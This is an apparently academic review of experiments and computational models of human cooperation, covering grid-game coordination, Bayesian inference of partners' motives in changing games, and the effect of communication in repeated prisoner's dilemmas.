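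Players also tended to avoid the destination that the other player was heading for, although the instructions said they did not need to. In *Spontaneous social coordination through visually grounded theory-of-mind*, Cheng, Main and colleagues (2025) found the same in adults and in children aged five to seven. People gave way if the other player had revealed a goal before them or at the same time, but not if they had revealed their own first. They behaved as if whoever first showed where they were going had a claim to that destination.

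## Cooperation as an abstract goal: the grid-game experiments and their model

In a prisoner's dilemma, the experimenter decides in advance which button means "cooperate". Two people who meet in a narrow corridor have to work out for themselves what cooperating would involve, find the movements that achieve it, and recognise it in what the other person does. Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, studied this problem with a simple video game in which two people move coloured circles around a grid. They avoided payoff tables partly because earlier work they cite shows that many people do not look at the payoffs that matter most, even after a lot of training.

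The rules came from *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012), which used such grids to compare computer programs. One of those grids shows how hard it can be to tell whether a move is friendly. Two players, A and B, have to pass each other, and neither can reach a goal unless the other steps aside. In a solution that one program found, A walks into B's goal and stands there. This looks like sabotage, but it lets B walk past to a far corner. A then goes back to the start, which leaves both players three steps from their goals, and they arrive together. Another program had each player assume that the other would help, but the players had no plan for cooperating and kept running into each other indefinitely.

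### One dilemma, move by move

In the 2016 experiment, both players simultaneously choose to move one square up, down, left or right, or to stay put. A player loses one point for attempting a move, even if it fails, and loses nothing for staying put. Only one player can occupy a square, so if both try to enter the same one, one of them is chosen at random to get in. Players cannot swap places. A player who reaches a goal of her own colour earns ten points, and the round ends as soon as either player does so. Both players can therefore score only if they reach their goals on the same turn.

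In one social dilemma, Blue and Yellow start on either side of an empty middle square. Just beyond it is a goal that either of them can use, two moves away from each. Each player also has a private goal on the outside, three moves away. The rules imply these payoffs:

| What the players do | What happens | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both head outwards | They arrive together on turn 3 | 7 | 7 |
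| Blue heads for the centre, Yellow outwards | Blue arrives on turn 2 and ends the round | 8 | −2 |
| Both head for the centre | Chance picks who enters the middle square; the winner gets 8 and the loser, who then stays put, gets −1 | 3.5 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Blue enters the middle square and pauses, Yellow heads outwards | They arrive together on turn 3 | 8 | 7 |

The first three rows resemble a prisoner's dilemma in which heading outwards is cooperating and heading for the centre is defecting. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare the game to a payoff table with T = 8, R = 7, P = 4 and S = −1.

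The last row has no counterpart in that table. Blue makes the same first move as a player who is going to take the centre, and she shows that her plan is different only when she pauses on the second turn. Munoz de Cote and Littman had expected their algorithm to send both players outwards in their version of this grid, but it found the plan with the pause.

This plan also makes the game a weaker test of temptation than it appears. A player loses no points by staying put, so Blue earns 8 whether or not she pauses, and Yellow would earn less than 7 by competing for the centre. Neither could gain by departing from the plan, even in a single round. Yellow still depends on Blue being willing to wait a turn, and they have to settle who gets the extra point. In this respect the game is closer to the battle of the sexes.

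### Planning as a single agent

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model describes how a player might find such plans. It gives each player a cooperative and a competitive way of planning. In the cooperative mode, she imagines a single "group agent" that controls both circles and tries to get the best result for the pair. The group agent's utility is

U_G = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the two players' points and w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on player 1. If w is 1/2, the group agent values the four rows of the table at 7, 3, 3.5 and 7.5, so it prefers the plan with the pause. The player then works out her own part:

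1. For each position s and each pair of moves (a₁, a₂), she calculates how much the group agent would gain by making those moves and then continuing as well as possible:

Q(s, a₁, a₂) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) [U_G + γ max Q(s′, a₁′, a₂′)].

The sum is over the positions s′ that could come next, the maximum is over the next pair of moves, and γ = 0.9 makes later points count slightly less.

2. The group agent chooses each pair of moves with probability proportional to exp(βQ). The researchers set β at 4, which makes better moves much more likely but leaves room for mistakes.

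3. She controls only her own circle. To find the probability of one of her moves, she adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it.

This is team reasoning written as an algorithm. The player's plan includes her partner's moves as well as her own, which the researchers link to Bratman's idea of meshing plans. A player who only cared about her partner's points would still have to predict the partner's moves separately. The plan covers every position, so it includes how to recover if the players collide.

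But a good joint plan can fail when the players act separately. In one of the coordination games, the players can circle each other clockwise or anticlockwise, and either works if both choose the same direction. The group agent values both equally, so if each player works out her part separately, each goes clockwise half the time, and they choose different directions half the time. In his doctoral thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, Kleiman-Weiner (2018) calls this loss the "cost of autonomy". It is the difference between what a player could expect if a group agent really moved both circles and what she can expect when each player follows the plan alone. He measures temptation separately, as the gain from making the best reply to a partner who is following the cooperative plan. A grid can therefore be hard to coordinate on without tempting players to deviate,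 or the reverse.

The competitive mode is a version of level-k reasoning in which the level-0 player heads straight for her goal, as if nobody else were on the grid, instead of moving at random. This behavior is easy to imagine in a spatial game but not in a payoff table. A level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 opponent. The researchers used level 1 throughout and report similar results with higher levels.

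### Who goes around

When several joint plans are equally good, the pair needs some way of choosing between them. In another grid, one player has to go around the other. The player who goes around earns 7 points and the one who waits earns 9. With w = 1/2, the group agent values the outcome at 8 whichever player goes around.

Unequal weights break the tie. If w is 0.6, the group agent assigns a value of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2 to the plan in which player 1 waits, and 7.8 to the plan in which she goes around. With β = 4, and ignoring the discount on later points, it is about five times as likely to choose the first plan. Two players who both assume this w will coordinate easily, though player 2 will score less than player 1. But if each thinks that she deserves the higher weight, both will wait for the other to move.

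In the model, players learn w from experience. They start at 1/2. After each round, each player asks which value of w would best explain what the two of them did:

P(w | H) ∝ P(H | w) P(w),

where H is the history of play. If player 1 went around last time, the history is easier to explain with a w below 1/2, so both players now expect her to go around again. A player who holds out for the better role can in this way secure it for later rounds, which the researchers relate to virtual bargaining.

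The weights cannot determine whether players go clockwise or anticlockwise, because both directions give each player the same points. The researchers therefore added a second kind of learning, which increases Q for pairs of moves that the two players have made before, so a lucky first success becomes a precedent. These precedents apply only to particular squares on a particular grid, but a pair could use the weight w on a new grid because it is part of the planning process.

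The w mechanism makes fixed roles more likely than taking turns. If player 1 has just taken the longer route, the model makes her more likely to take it again, so the two keep earning 7 and 9. Alternating would give each an average of 8. Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm, which also plans for a weighted sum of the players' payoffs, searches for the fairest efficient result and often reaches it by alternating. Pairs in Cason, Lau and Mui's experiment also often took turns. A good test of this part of the model would therefore be whether people on these grids keep fixed roles or take turns.

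### Working out what the partner is trying to do

A player in the model also has to decide which mode to use. After each round, she compares how well the two modes explain her partner's moves. This is a simple form of theory of mind, the ability to infer another's goals from behaviour. By Bayes' rule,

P(I | D) ∝ P(D | I) P(I),

where I is the partner's mode and D the moves she has seen.

How much she learns depends on the game. Suppose she starts out thinking that each mode is equally likely, and that a cooperative partner would make the observed moves with probability 0.9. In a dilemma, a competitive partner might make them with probability 0.05, in which case she should become 95 percent sure that the partner is cooperating. In a coordination game, where even a selfish player wants to arrive together, a competitive partner might make them with probability 0.6, and she should be only 60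 percent sure. (All of these probabilities are invented.)

She can then reciprocate, even if her movements look nothing like her partner's. For instance, she might apply Tit-for-Tat to goals instead of moves, planning cooperatively if her partner seems to have done so and competitively if not.

Kleiman-Weiner tested this kind of inference in his thesis by showing people short sequences of play and asking how cooperative each player was. In the dilemma described above, people judged both players cooperative after a single outward move. A player who moved towards the centre seemed slightly competitive, but if she then paused, people judged her as cooperative as her partner. When both players moved towards the centre and collided, people judged both competitive, but if one of them then paused, people judged her cooperative.

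The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with people's across these sequences and others from a grid based on a four-way road junction, but it overestimated how cooperative players seemed when they collided at the junction. Observers can therefore recognise a cooperative plan from a few moves, even one that starts like an attack. This does not show that players infer intentions in the same way while choosing their own moves. *Theory of Minds (2019)* extends this kind of inference to larger groups, where an observer must work out who is cooperating with whom.

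### What the pairs did

For the main experiment, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues randomly paired people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After a short single-player tutorial, each pair played one grid 30 times. There were four grids, two coordination games and two social dilemmas, with about 50 pairs playing each. Players earned bonuses in proportion to their points. The researchers counted a round as cooperative if both players reached a goal.

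In every grid, some pairs settled on a cooperative plan, but more did so in the coordination games. The averages don't show how much pairs differed. In the coordination games, most pairs cooperated in a large share of rounds, while a minority rarely did. In the dilemmas, most pairs rarely cooperated, and a minority did so in a large share of rounds.

To test the model, the researchers used it to infer the partner's mode and the norms the pair had formed from the pair's earlier rounds, and then to predict the next round. They used the same parameters for every pair. They compared each pair's predicted rate of cooperation with its actual rate. They also tested two reduced models, each restricted to one mode. The table gives the correlations.

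| Grid | Full model | Cooperative mode only | Competitive mode only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game A | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Coordination game B | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Social dilemma C | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Social dilemma D | 0.97 | −0.03 | −0.09 |

Game A has two directions, and in game C a player has to go around. In game B, the cooperative mode alone does nearly as well as the full model. In dilemma D, neither reduced model helps identify which pairs cooperated.

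### How much the fit shows

The correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 are less impressive than they look, because the model had access to each pair's earlier rounds. A rule that predicts, without any planning or inference, that a pair will repeat whatever it did in the previous round would also do well. Over 30 rounds, its predicted number of cooperative rounds can differ from the true number by at most one. Because the pairs varied so widely in how often they cooperated, the rule's correlation with the data would be close to 1.

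The comparison with the reduced models is more informative because it shows that a model must somehow respond to the partner's record. A model with only one mode cannot switch from cooperating to competing when a partner does, which probably explains why it could not distinguish the pairs in dilemma D. People's behaviour in the dilemmas evidently depended on their history with that particular partner. But the rule that repeats the last round would also capture this dependence, so the comparison leaves open whether people respond by inferring intentions and imagining a group agent.

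A harder test would be to simulate whole sessions with the model, given only the grid, as Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder did with their learning model for the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers could also test whether the model predicts the routes people take, because a count of joint arrivals does not show whether both players headed outwards or Blue took the centre and paused. It also does not show who took the longer route or whether players alternated.

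Joint arrivals could have several other explanations. Players might repeat routes that earned high scores, or they might cooperate because they fear retaliation. In Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm, the players follow a jointly efficient plan and back it with a threat of punishment, as in the folk theorem. In their version of the dilemma, which uses larger payoffs, this raises each player's expected score from 46.5 to 88.8. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose the same rules partly so that others could compare such models with their data, but they did not report a comparison.

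The researchers did not tell players how many rounds there would be, because players might have stopped cooperating near a known end. As a result, the continuation probability was unknown. One player may have expected five more rounds and another fifty, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of these expectations from the effect of the grid. Without a known continuation probability, researchers also cannot calculate these games' SizeBAD, the confidence in a partner that a player needs for cooperating to be worthwhile.

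The analysis also includes only pairs who finished all 30 rounds. A game ended early if someone ran out of time on two moves in a row, and people can leave an online experiment. If players were more likely to give up on an uncooperative partner, the results overstate how often strangers cooperate.

Two related studies did compare group planning with an alternative. In *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016), 25 pairs played 20 rounds in a hallway three squares wide. Each player started on the other's goal, and each earned ten cents if they reached their goals at the same time, so they had no conflict of interest. They had to use different rows to pass each other.

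Suppose player 1 passes through the centre and player 2 along the top. If player 1 expects her partner to use the top again, she does equally well in the centre or at the bottom. If player 2 expects player 1 to use the centre again, the top and bottom are equally good. If both choose at random between their good options, they repeat the successful pattern only a quarter of the time, and a quarter of the time they meet in the bottom row. Players who think about what "we" do should stick to the pattern instead.

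People changed rows in only 14 percent of rounds, close to what Ho and colleagues' group-planning model predicted and far below what the best-reply model predicted. The number of collisions was between the two predictions. The researchers note, though, that a player who makes best replies but repeats her last choice whenever she is indifferent would also rarely change rows. The low rate of row changes therefore counts only against best-reply reasoning that lacks this inertia.

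*Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"* compared the group model with a different alternative, in which hunters learn by trial and error and share the reward for a catch. Three hunters had to corner one of several prey on a screen. In the group model, each hunter infers which prey an imagined "we" is pursuing and joins in. Human teams and teams of group-model hunters kept catching prey as the number of prey increased, while the reward-sharing hunters tended to split up and chase different ones. Replacing humans in a team with group-model hunters didn't harm its performance, but adding reward-sharing hunters did.

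This is better evidence for group planning than the correlations from the 2016 grids, since sharing a reward was not enough to keep a team together. But the reward-sharing hunters represent only one way of training a computer program. People who share a reward could also converge on a target in other ways, such as by following whoever moves first. All three hunters gained from a catch, so the experiment does not show how people choose between cooperating and competing.

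### Taking cooperation to a new grid

Treating cooperation as an abstract goal is attractive mainly because people could carry the goal from one situation to another. A player who has learned that their partner is trying to help them both can start planning at once on a new grid, where a learned sequence of moves such as "go left, then up" would not help. The 2016 experiment could not test this, because each pair played a single grid throughout. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues described transfer to new environments as work in progress, and the 2018 thesis chapter repeats this.

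A direct test would have pairs play one dilemma for a while, then move them to another in which their old routes are useless. If the model is right, pairs who cooperated before should cooperate from the first round on the new grid, and pairs who fought should keep fighting. Some players should get a new partner at the switch, to show whether a cooperative start depends on what people have learned about their partner or comes from a general habit of cooperating. A test of w would need two grids that both require someone to take a longer route. Whoever took it on the first grid should then tend to take it on the second.

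Ho and colleagues ran the closest thing to this test, with 45 pairs, three of which they excluded because of technical errors. The pairs played ten rounds in a courtyard where they could walk straight towards their goals through entrances in a wall, and then ten in a courtyard where they first had to walk up to reach the entrances. The rows the pairs used in the first courtyard were clearly related to the rows they used in the second, which would not have happened if they had started again from scratch.

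To explain how a norm could travel, Ho and colleagues represent it as a small extra reward for positions with a certain feature:

R = R_individual + θᵀΦ(s).

Here Φ(s) lists the features of a position, such as "player 1 is above her goal", and θ gives the weight on each. Players infer θ from what the pair has done so far and expect each other to follow it. Unlike the precedents in the other model, such a norm applies wherever the feature appears. A mixture of norms fitted the results best, with 79 percent of the weight on positions relative to the goal, 21 percent on positions relative to the entrances, and none on the players' positions relative to each other.

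The pairs therefore carried either a convention or an individual habit over to the new layout. Everyone kept the same partner, so a player who simply liked walking above her goal would have produced the same pattern without any shared norm about what "we" do. The players also had no reason to compete in either courtyard, so the experiment does not show that trust survives when players have a new opportunity to exploit each other.

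*Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”*, Kleiman-Weiner's summary of his thesis, reports that anonymous pairs reciprocated even when the game changed after every interaction, and that people in new environments found new movements to carry out the same cooperative or competitive intention. This evidence is needed to support the model, but the summary gives no figures, so readers cannot judge how strong the effect was or whether simpler explanations would fit.

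Transfer may also come from something other than reasoning about a partner's intentions. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained AI agents by trial and error on many different cooperative tasks, always with the same partner. The agents learned general skills that helped them work with new partners on new problems. People may have learned similar skills from a lifetime of getting past each other in corridors and doorways. To show that people carry over a belief about a specific partner, an experiment would need a grid on which players do worse if they trust the wrong person.

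## Inferring a partner's motives when the game keeps changing

Tit-for-Tat and Grim work only in games where the same two moves come up every round and everyone knows which one counts as cooperation. Suppose Alice paid 1 point yesterday to give Bob 3. Today Bob can pay 3 points to give her 4, give her 2 for free, or do nothing. He can't copy her move, as Tit-for-Tat requires, because it isn't among his options. If he chooses the free favour over the expensive one, Alice can't apply Grim, because it doesn't define whether that counts as defection.

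Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, simulated players who faced new payoffs in every round. One type played Tit-for-Tat, and the others maximised their own payoff plus λ times the opponent's, where λ was 0 (selfish), 1 (altruistic) or −1 (spiteful). For each λ, one version assumed that the opponent chose at random, and another inferred the opponent's λ from past choices. Types that earned more became more common.

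When every game was a prisoner's dilemma, Tit-for-Tat took over the population, even though the payoffs kept changing. When other symmetric games were included, it died out because it ignored the current payoffs when choosing its moves. The population ended up about 70 percent selfish players who made no inferences and 30 percent selfish players who did. When the two players' payoffs could also differ, Tit-for-Tat earned no more than random choice, and the selfish players who inferred λ took over.

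Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"*, likewise argue that attributing preferences to others helps when new games keep appearing. But in Qi and Vul's simulations, the players who gained from attributing preferences were selfish. Knowing what a partner wants makes her easier to predict, and a selfish player can exploit that.

### A player who values her own kind

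Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a player who uses such inferences to decide whom to help. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility is

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ Rⱼ,

where Rᵢ is its own payoff, the sum is over the other players, Rⱼ is player j's payoff, and Bᵢⱼ is its belief, from 0 to 1, that j has the same utility function. A Reciprocator who is certain that her partner is another Reciprocator values his points as much as her own. If she is certain that he isn't, she ignores them.

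This definition works in any game with known payoffs. If a player can pay c to give her partner G, she helps when her belief B is above c/G. Paying 1 to give 3 requires a belief above 33 percent, and paying 3 to give 4 requires one above 75 percent. A Reciprocator who is 50 percent sure of her partner will do the first favour and refuse the second, so refusing an expensive favour is not a sign of selfishness.

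She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new belief in type U ∝ P(action | U, game, actor's beliefs) × old belief in type U.

At the start, she assigns a probability of 1/2 to her partner being a Reciprocator and divides the rest equally among the other types. In the main simulations, the other types are a Selfish type, who values only his own payoff, and an Altruistic type, who values everyone's payoff equally.

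### Two refusals, two judgements

In the give-or-keep game, one player either pays 1 to give the other 3 ("give") or does nothing ("keep"), and then they swap roles. Suppose players do the opposite of what they intend 5 percent of the time, and Bob, a Reciprocator, is judging Alice.

1. Alice moves first and keeps. If she were a Reciprocator, giving would have been worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to her, so she would have kept only by accident. The same is true of an Altruistic player. The probability of keeping is therefore 0.05 for a Reciprocator, 0.95 for a Selfish player and 0.05 for an Altruistic one.
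2. Bob multiplies these by his starting beliefs of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives 0.025, 0.2375 and 0.0125. Dividing each by their sum, he is now 9 percent sure that Alice is a Reciprocator and 86 percent sure that she is Selfish.
3. Now suppose instead that Bob moved first and kept. By the same calculation, Alice should be only 9 percent sure that he is a Reciprocator. Giving would be worth −1 + 0.09 × 3 = −0.73 to her, so she should keep even if she is a Reciprocator herself.
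4. If she does keep, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator rises to 66 percent.

The table includes the same calculation for when Alice gives.

| What Bob has seen | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic | Bob's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps, unprovoked | 9% | 86% | 5% | Keep |
| Bob keeps, then Alice keeps | 66% | 33% | 2% | Give |
| Alice gives, unprompted | 66% | 2% | 33% | Give |
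| Bob keeps, then Alice gives | 9% | 5% | 86% | Keep |

If Bob refused by accident, the pair recovers quickly. He gives on his next turn, Alice's belief in him returns to 50 percent, and she gives too. Two Tit-for-Tat players taking turns would keep refusing each other until another accident.

Early refusals do more damage than later ones. If Alice gives once, Bob gives in return and she then refuses to give, her gift and her refusal cancel out. Bob's belief about her motives returns to 50 percent, and he forgives her. He would not have forgiven her if she had refused on her first move.

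The result in the last row is less attractive. If Alice overlooks Bob's refusal, she looks Altruistic to him, so he takes her gifts and returns nothing. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the Reciprocator a "parochial cooperator" for this reason. People seem to behave differently, at least in Fudenberg and colleagues' noisy prisoner's dilemmas, where many players left a first defection unpunished and hardly anyone exploited them for it.

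### How Bob avoids an endless regress

To judge Alice's refusal, Bob needs to know what she believes about him. That depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. Earlier models cut this chain off after a few steps, but the number of beliefs to track still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues replace the chain with the beliefs of an imaginary onlooker who sees only what both players saw. Even if Bob knows his refusal was an accident, he uses the onlooker's 9 percent when he judges Alice's reply, because Alice saw only the refusal.

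In a larger population, the Reciprocator keeps a separate set of beliefs for each group of players who have witnessed something together. The number of sets grows in proportion to the population if every interaction is private or every interaction is public. If everyone sees some interactions but only those involved see others, the number can reach 2ᴺ for N players. The method also assumes that witnesses agree on what happened.

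### Success in simulated populations

The Game Generator, a program written to test the Reciprocator, produces a new game for every interaction. One player chooses from a random list of options or does nothing. If she chooses an option, she loses c points and another player gains c + b points, where c averages 1 and b averages 5. The simulated population had ten players, who occasionally copied someone else's type, usually that of a player with a high payoff.

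With errors in 2.5 percent of choices, Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair interacted at least three times. In shorter relationships, Selfish players won. With nine interactions per pair, Reciprocators did better than Selfish players as long as the error rate was below 30 percent.

Reciprocators could also succeed when no pair met twice, provided that enough interactions were public. They then withstood accidents in more than 20 percent of choices. Mistakes in what players saw were more harmful, and Selfish players won once the rate of these mistakes reached 7.5 percent. The difference arises because Reciprocators use an imaginary onlooker to judge what others know, and two players who have seen different things will each misjudge what the other knows.

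The next experiment used an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat, win-stay-lose-shift and several other fixed strategies. Without the Reciprocator, win-stay-lose-shift was the most common strategy when players moved at the same time, errors were rare and games were long. Always Defect took over in harsher conditions. Once the Reciprocator was added, it became the most common strategy in nearly all conditions, although Always Defect still won when games were very short or errors very frequent. The fixed cooperative strategies failed once the error rate exceeded 10 percent, while the Reciprocator kept succeeding up to two or three times that rate.

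Win-stay-lose-shift returns to cooperation after each round of mutual defection, so Always Defect exploits it every second round. The Reciprocator stops helping Always Defect because it soon infers with high confidence that this partner is selfish.

The contest favoured the Reciprocator in some ways. Its starting beliefs covered every type of player in the population. The contest also did not penalise computation, although *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* shows that a strategy's success can depend on the penalty for its complexity within one game and across many. In the changing games, the researchers left out Tit-for-Tat because it needs labelled moves. They could have included a simple rule that doesn't need them, such as "help anyone who helped me last time".

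The Reciprocator's evolutionary success in a simulation shows that a population of such players could sustain cooperation under the conditions the researchers chose, but not that people reason this way. Experimental results partly contradict the model. The Reciprocator picks the best action in the current game and gives no weight to later rounds, so it would start a one-round game just as it starts a long one. But Dal Bó's players soon stopped cooperating in one-round games, and most cooperation by Reuben and Suetens's second movers was strategic. The model might explain some of the decline in cooperation if the Reciprocator learned from experience how many people share its motives, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues left this for later work.

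### What people infer about other players

There is better evidence that people look for motives when the game changes. In four studies with 501 adults, van Baar and colleagues (2021) had participants predict another player's choices across four kinds of game, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Participants predicted well by working out stable motives such as greed or risk aversion. They then applied what they had learned to a different game, where they could pay to check whether an employee was shirking. They checked employees they considered greedy more often than those they considered risk-averse.

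Vigil-Escalera, van Baar and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others' behavior*, repeated the prediction task with 127 Dutch people aged 10 to 20. Each participant watched four programmed players make 16 choices apiece, with different payoffs every time. One player was greedy, one was risk-averse, and the other two each did the exact opposite of one of them. Participants correctly predicted 74 percent of the greedy player's choices and 75 percent of the risk-averse player's, but only 42 and 43 percent of their opposites' choices, which is worse than guessing. They apparently expected the players to have human motives and kept making predictions on that basis even when those motives didn't fit.

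A model in which participants inferred their partner's motives fit 115 of the 127 participants better than a model in which they learned about each type of game separately. Older participants were more likely to consider more than one motive, and inferring risk aversion in particular became more common between early and mid-adolescence.

That matters because a cautious partner and a greedy one may both defect, but reassurance can persuade only the cautious one to cooperate. The Reciprocator can't make this distinction, because none of the types it includes is afraid of being cheated. Motives also seem stable enough to be worth learning. *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* reports that people have different reasons for returning a favour, and that each person's reason stays much the same throughout an experiment.

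In these prediction tasks, however, participants were spectators. A player whose money depends on a partner might reason more carefully, or might just react to the partner's last move.

### Working out who is doing what

Partners who want the same result still have to guess each other's plans. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Too Many Cooks*, using simulated cooks who share a kitchen and can't talk. To make a salad, the cooks must chop a tomato and a lettuce, put them on a plate and deliver it, and they can order these steps in several ways. In the researchers' method, Bayesian Delegation, each cook considers every way of assigning cooks to tasks. Two cooks with two tasks have four possible assignments, because they can split the tasks in two ways or work together on either one.

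Each cook first favours assignments that would finish quickly. She then raises the probability of an assignment when the others' movements would carry it out efficiently, and acts on the most likely one. If it has her sharing a task, she plans for both cooks as a single group, as in the 2016 grid-game model. The table shows the average number of steps to finish a recipe when all cooks use the same method.

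| Method | Two cooks | Three cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same starting beliefs, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Updated beliefs, but no assignment favoured at the start | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Never works with another cook on one task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Ignores what the others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two cooks, watching the partner saved only about two steps, which could be due to chance. Sensible starting beliefs and the ability to share a task mattered much more. With three cooks, inference saved about seven steps.

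Wu and colleagues also showed 60 people short scenes from these kitchens and asked which task each cook was doing. In one scene, a cook puts a tomato down on the counter. She could be passing it to her partner or freeing her hands to chop the lettuce, and her next few steps make passing more likely. Bayesian Delegation matched people's judgements more closely than any of the other four methods did, but the researchers had tuned one number in the model to fit those judgements. These participants, too, only watched the cooks.

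Making a salad takes a few dozen steps, but many human partnerships last for years. In their review *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, Collins, Wong and colleagues point out that current models can't explain how people keep track of a partner over such periods. Unexpected considerations keep coming up, and the calculations would take more time and memory than people have. They suggest that people build small, rough theories of a partner that cover only what matters at the moment, and revise them.

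### Motives or scripts?

People might predict a partner's moves from something simpler than motives, such as a familiar routine. A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing does not need to know where that person is going, because most people follow the same routine there. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds a prediction method on this idea. A language model writes many short programs that could have produced the moves seen so far, such as "patrol the grid clockwise". The method gives more weight to programs that fit those moves and uses them to predict the next ones.

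Ten people acted out ten such routines on a grid, and 25 others watched 20 moves at a time and predicted the next five. The method predicted about as well as these observers and better than a rival program that inferred goals and beliefs. When the researchers moved computer-controlled players to a new grid, the method predicted their moves less well than before, but still better than its rivals did. Predicting someone's moves in a new setting therefore doesn't prove that the observer understands their motives.

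The test suited scripts, however, because the researchers had told people which routine to act out, and each person was alone on the grid, with no partner to help or cheat. Human observers still predicted some tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, much better than the method did. Jha and colleagues suggest that people may use scripts for some behaviour and goals for other behaviour. Max Kleiman-Weiner is an author of both this paper and the one on the Reciprocator.

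Simple mechanisms can also raise cooperation without any inference about motives. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, simulated a game that switched between higher and lower rewards for cooperation. One type of player estimated how often its partner cooperated after each move and then played the same way. This player raised cooperation when ordinary Tit-for-Tat was absent from the population. Partners can also fall into separate roles without much insight. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* notes that even models based on imitation produce some specialisation.

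The distinction between a motive and a rule is partly one of wording. Vigil-Escalera and colleagues' greedy player shared his coins unless keeping them could earn him more than ten. That describes a motive, but it is also a rule as short as Tit-for-Tat. The rule carries over to new games because it refers to payoffs instead of labelled moves.

An experiment could still separate particular rules from particular motives. Suppose Ben has paid 1 to give his partner 3, but refused to pay 3 to give her 4. He may have a rule of helping whenever it costs no more than 1, or he may value her points half as much as his own. Two new choices would tell these apart:

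| New choice | Rule: help if it costs 1 or less | Motive: her points count half |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 to give 1.5 | Help | Refuse (0.75 is less than 1) |
| Pay 3 to give 10 | Refuse | Help (5 is more than 3) |

Ben's choices would show which description fits him. To learn how his partner thinks of him, researchers could pay her to predict these choices. They would have to list the competing rules in advance, because a rule such as "help if she gains more than twice what it costs me" predicts the same choices as the motive.

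Another test would keep both players' moves the same and change only what Alice knows. Bob refuses to help, and then Alice refuses. She has seen his refusal in only half the pairs, and Bob knows whether she has. If he judges her motives as the Reciprocator does, he should help her next time only if she had seen his refusal. If he just copies her last move, he will refuse in both cases.

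## What communication adds, with human and with AI partners

Communication lets players ask what their partners intend, but talk in these experiments is non-binding. A player can promise to cooperate and then defect, and the rules don't penalize the lie. Even so, messages were enough to bring groups of four in Boczoń and colleagues' study from almost no first-round cooperation to nearly full cooperation.

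### Why a non-binding message might work

Take a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 37, R = 30, P = 17, S = 0 and δ = 0.8, so that a supergame lasts five rounds on average. If the only strategies are Grim and Always Defect, a player expects these totals:

| Own strategy | Partner plays Grim | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim** | 150 | 68 |
| **Always Defect** | 105 | 85 |

Choosing Grim rather than always defecting gains 45 points against a partner who plays Grim and loses 17 against one who always defects. SizeBAD, the probability of a Grim partner above which Grim is the better choice, is therefore 17/(45 + 17), or about 0.27.

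Now suppose she tells her partner that she will cooperate. If he believes her and plays Grim, she does best by keeping her word, which earns her 150 points instead of 105. But the message doesn't prove that she plans to cooperate, because a player who plans to defect throughout would also send it. That player earns 105 points if her partner believes the message and 85 if he doesn't.

It could still help by reducing strategic uncertainty. Two people who have both proposed cooperation at least have the same equilibrium in mind. People may also feel committed to what they have said and dislike breaking their word even when it would pay. Finally, talk may repair cooperation after a defection, if players can explain themselves or agree to start again. Different evidence would point to each of these:

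| What talk may do | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Reduce doubt about the partner | Players' stated beliefs change after talking. Reading the partner's plan works as well as a conversation, and talk adds little if players already know the plan. |
| Create a commitment | People keep promises in a round they know is the last, when breaking them pays. |
| Repair cooperation | After the same breakdown, pairs who can talk return to cooperation more often than pairs who can't. |

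### What silent players wish they could say

Cooper and Kagel (2023), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, used chats between teammates to study players' reasoning. They put 116 students at Ohio State University into two-person teams. Teammates chatted with each other before choosing but could not message the opposing team. Another 104 students played alone. With δ = 0.9, SizeBAD was 0.26.

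In early supergames, the teams most often chose Always Defect, mainly because they feared that their opponents would defect. More than half of the teams that began this way later switched to a more cooperative strategy, and they rarely went back. They had realised that mutual cooperation paid more in the long run, so they cooperated for a few rounds to see whether the other team would follow. They called this "leading by example". One team complained that "this is all so hard without communication" and thought a single sentence to the other side would be enough.

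These conversations are unusually direct evidence that doubt about the partner keeps silent players from cooperating. However, teams cooperated somewhat less than individuals at first and more later, and when teammates disagreed about changing course, the team usually did not change.

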